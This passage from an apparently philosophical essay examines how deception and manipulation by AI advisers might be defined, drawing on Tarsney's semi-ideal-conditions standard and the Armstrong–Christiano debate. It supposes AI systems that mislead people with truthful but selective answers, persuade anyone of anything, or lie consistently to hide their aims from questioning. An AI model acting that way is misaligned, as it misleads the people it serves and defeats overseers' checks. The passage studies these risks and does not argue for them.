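The insurer's website is a harder case because its readers care about different things. The earlier calculation counted a pound's worth of one person's time the same as a pound of another's hospital bill. Someone who thinks ruining a few people is worse than slightly annoying many would give the bills more weight. A survey of readers' beliefs can't settle how much weight the bills should get, but the choice makes little difference here because the losses are £108,000 and the reading time is worth only £250.

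All this concerns which beliefs are worth predicting. Once someone has picked out the exclusion, predicting what Ana will think about it depends no more on values than it did before.

### What Ana would think on reflection

We can check a customer's belief about an insurance policy against the contract. Many questions have no such document, so we need another standard for deciding whether a listener has been misled. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes that a statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". In these conditions, she has been presented with all the available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think about it.

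The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney leaves out much of what philosophers usually include in ideal conditions. The listener gets only information that is available to humanity, for example on the public internet. She need not draw the right conclusions from it, reason well or have unlimited time. Tarsney wants researchers to be able to put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they think, without first settling controversial questions about rationality or value.

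The alternative would be to ask whether a statement moves people towards the beliefs they ought to have. That test could allow an AI to hide true evidence about a vaccine's side effects because it expected people to overreact. Tarsney thinks permitting this would in effect train AI systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators.

Ana would be almost certain of the exclusion if she had the policy and an afternoon to read it. The adviser's silence moved her away from that belief, so on this definition it was deceptive, whatever he intended, and equally so towards Dan. Tarsney similarly defines a statement as manipulative if it tends to move someone away from the choice she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. The adviser's sentence was manipulative towards Ana, who would otherwise have bought the extra cover, but not towards Dan, who had no use for it.

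The standard still requires someone to judge what is relevant and how much time is enough. This is easy for a question about one clause in a contract. It is much harder if the question is whether off-piste skiing is too dangerous, because two researchers could choose different accident statistics, medical reports and skiers' memoirs, and the same reader might reach a different conclusion from each selection. She would do the reasoning herself, but the researchers' choices would have affected it.

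The definition also has a gap. Suppose the adviser has learned privately that the insurer will soon make its rescue service much slower, and Ana takes his silence to mean that nothing will change. He has misled her in the ordinary sense, but reading everything publicly available wouldn't correct her belief.

Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single AI model by testing people in semi-ideal conditions would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and suggests training other AI systems to do most of it. Those systems would have to predict what people would conclude after a long inquiry, which is a factual question once someone has specified the inquiry.

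None of this is needed to predict what Ana will actually believe when she leaves the office. Assuming a high standard of reasoning can even make the prediction less accurate. In Enke's experiment, many people ignored missing information altogether, so an adviser who assumed that all his customers reasoned well would be wrong about what many of them believe.

### Three meanings of "value-laden"

The disagreement is partly about words, because people can mean at least three things when they say that a task depends on values. They may mean that an adviser needs to know what the listener values, that he needs to make value judgements himself (for instance, about whose losses to count more heavily), or that he needs to want what the listener wants. An adviser can know the listener's values without sharing them, as a confidence trickster can know what his victims want at least as well as their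 friends do.

| Where values may enter | Knowing the listener's values | Making value judgements | Sharing the listener's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she expects to hear | Yes, but mainly what she thinks will seem important to the speaker | No | No |
| Telling her beliefs from her desires | Yes, if one sees only her choices | A few, about what counts as reasonable | Perhaps a few basic ones, if Davidson was right |
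| What she considers normal | Yes, if her ideals affect what she expects | No | No |
| Which false beliefs count | Yes | Yes, if listeners' interests conflict | No |
| What she would think on reflection | Only for judging her choices | Yes, about relevance and time | No |

The first three rows concern predicting her beliefs, which mostly requires information about her. A predictor needs some idea of what skiers care about and what they think advisers should tell them, but it doesn't need their views on most other things. "Producing a false belief" is therefore only mildly value-laden under the earlier definition, which requires a lot of information about what people care about.

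Most of the value judgements are in the last two rows, which concern what to do with the predictions. Two advisers could agree on what each of the website's readers will believe and still disagree about which exclusions to put on the first page.

The last column is nearly empty, as one would expect from Kornai's comparison with adults and children. This helps anyone who hopes to build an honest adviser without first giving it human values, but it also helps a dishonest adviser just as much.

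### Explanation and manipulation

Stuart Armstrong argues that manipulation can't be fully separated from explanation without using values. Someone who explains a difficult subject simplifies it, leaves things out, and emphasises whatever will help the listener follow. A skilled manipulator does the same, and may say nothing false. The only difference seems to be whether the listener ends up understanding the matter better, and Armstrong thinks people must use some of their values to judge that. Some religious groups, for example, regard ordinary secular schooling as indoctrination.

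*The limits of corrigibility* describes an ageing billionaire who is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet to fetch the family photo albums. The billionaire doesn't have time to look through them all, so the valet could decide how the money is divided by putting a few flattering or unflattering pictures on top. It would be better to choose a representative selection, and better still to ask the billionaire what he wants to base his decision on.

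Suppose the billionaire says that he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? Or suppose the billionaire wants to give money to charity and asks what makes a charity good. His ideas are so vague that the valet could lead him to any of several answers that fit what he already believes.

Armstrong argues that forbidding particular techniques, such as threats and emotional abuse, is pointless if an AI can talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. He concludes that one would have to judge the result, by comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with what they ideally should. This comparison requires most of the work of finding out what people truly value. He allows that an AI might not need to do all of that work, since it could aim for a range of acceptable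 results. He also thinks that getting an AI to give accurate and informative answers may be a separate, solvable problem.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, disputed this in the comments. He thought one could judge an AI by what it is trying to achieve, or by how some idealised process of deliberation would assess its actions, rather than by its manners or the eventual outcome. He argued that a user could ask the AI what it was trying to do in a conversation and, if it said it was trying to get him to believe something, tell it to stop. An AI with something to hide would have to lie, and keep its lies consistent as he asked more questions. Christiano therefore saw no blurry ground between behaving well and constructing an elaborate deception.

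Armstrong answered that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful replies. For example, the valet could say that he was trying to help his employer write the will as well as possible. Another commenter imagined an AI that sincerely offers to explain the arguments about some moral question but gives certain kinds of argument too much weight. Even though it answers every question honestly, the user ends up convinced of something wrong. The commenter thought the same could happen with a belief about facts. Christiano accepted that such mistakes are possible. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, and didn't expect it to remove all risk of moral error.

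His test would work best on a salesman who hides exclusions on purpose. If Ana's adviser had forgotten to mention the exclusion, she would not have caught him in a lie by asking about his motives, and she would have had to ask about skiing to find the problem.

A researcher who works on giving AI humanlike motives recently reached a gloomier conclusion than Armstrong's. On this account, people call influence manipulation when they attribute a person's action to someone else's will instead of her own, which they imagine as having no earlier causes. A system that modelled people very well would see that all their choices have causes and that good advice changes those choices as predictably as bad advice does, so the concept of manipulation would give it little guidance. People also tend to choose between the words "advice" and "manipulation" according to whether they like the influence.

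The researcher considers making an AI indifferent to what its listeners believe, but rejects this because nobody can explain something difficult and unfamiliar without caring whether the listener understands it. The researcher tentatively concludes that manipulation has no exact definition that would be useful for alignment.

That argument is more persuasive about desires than about beliefs. Telling Ana about the exclusion would change what she buys, but she would still want to ski without risking her savings. We can also check her beliefs against the policy, but we have nothing similar to check a new desire against. If the adviser spends twenty minutes describing fresh snow to Dan, Dan may book a skiing holiday without acquiring any false beliefs. Deciding whether the adviser had informed or manipulated him would require knowing a lot about Dan, and perhaps about how people ought to live.
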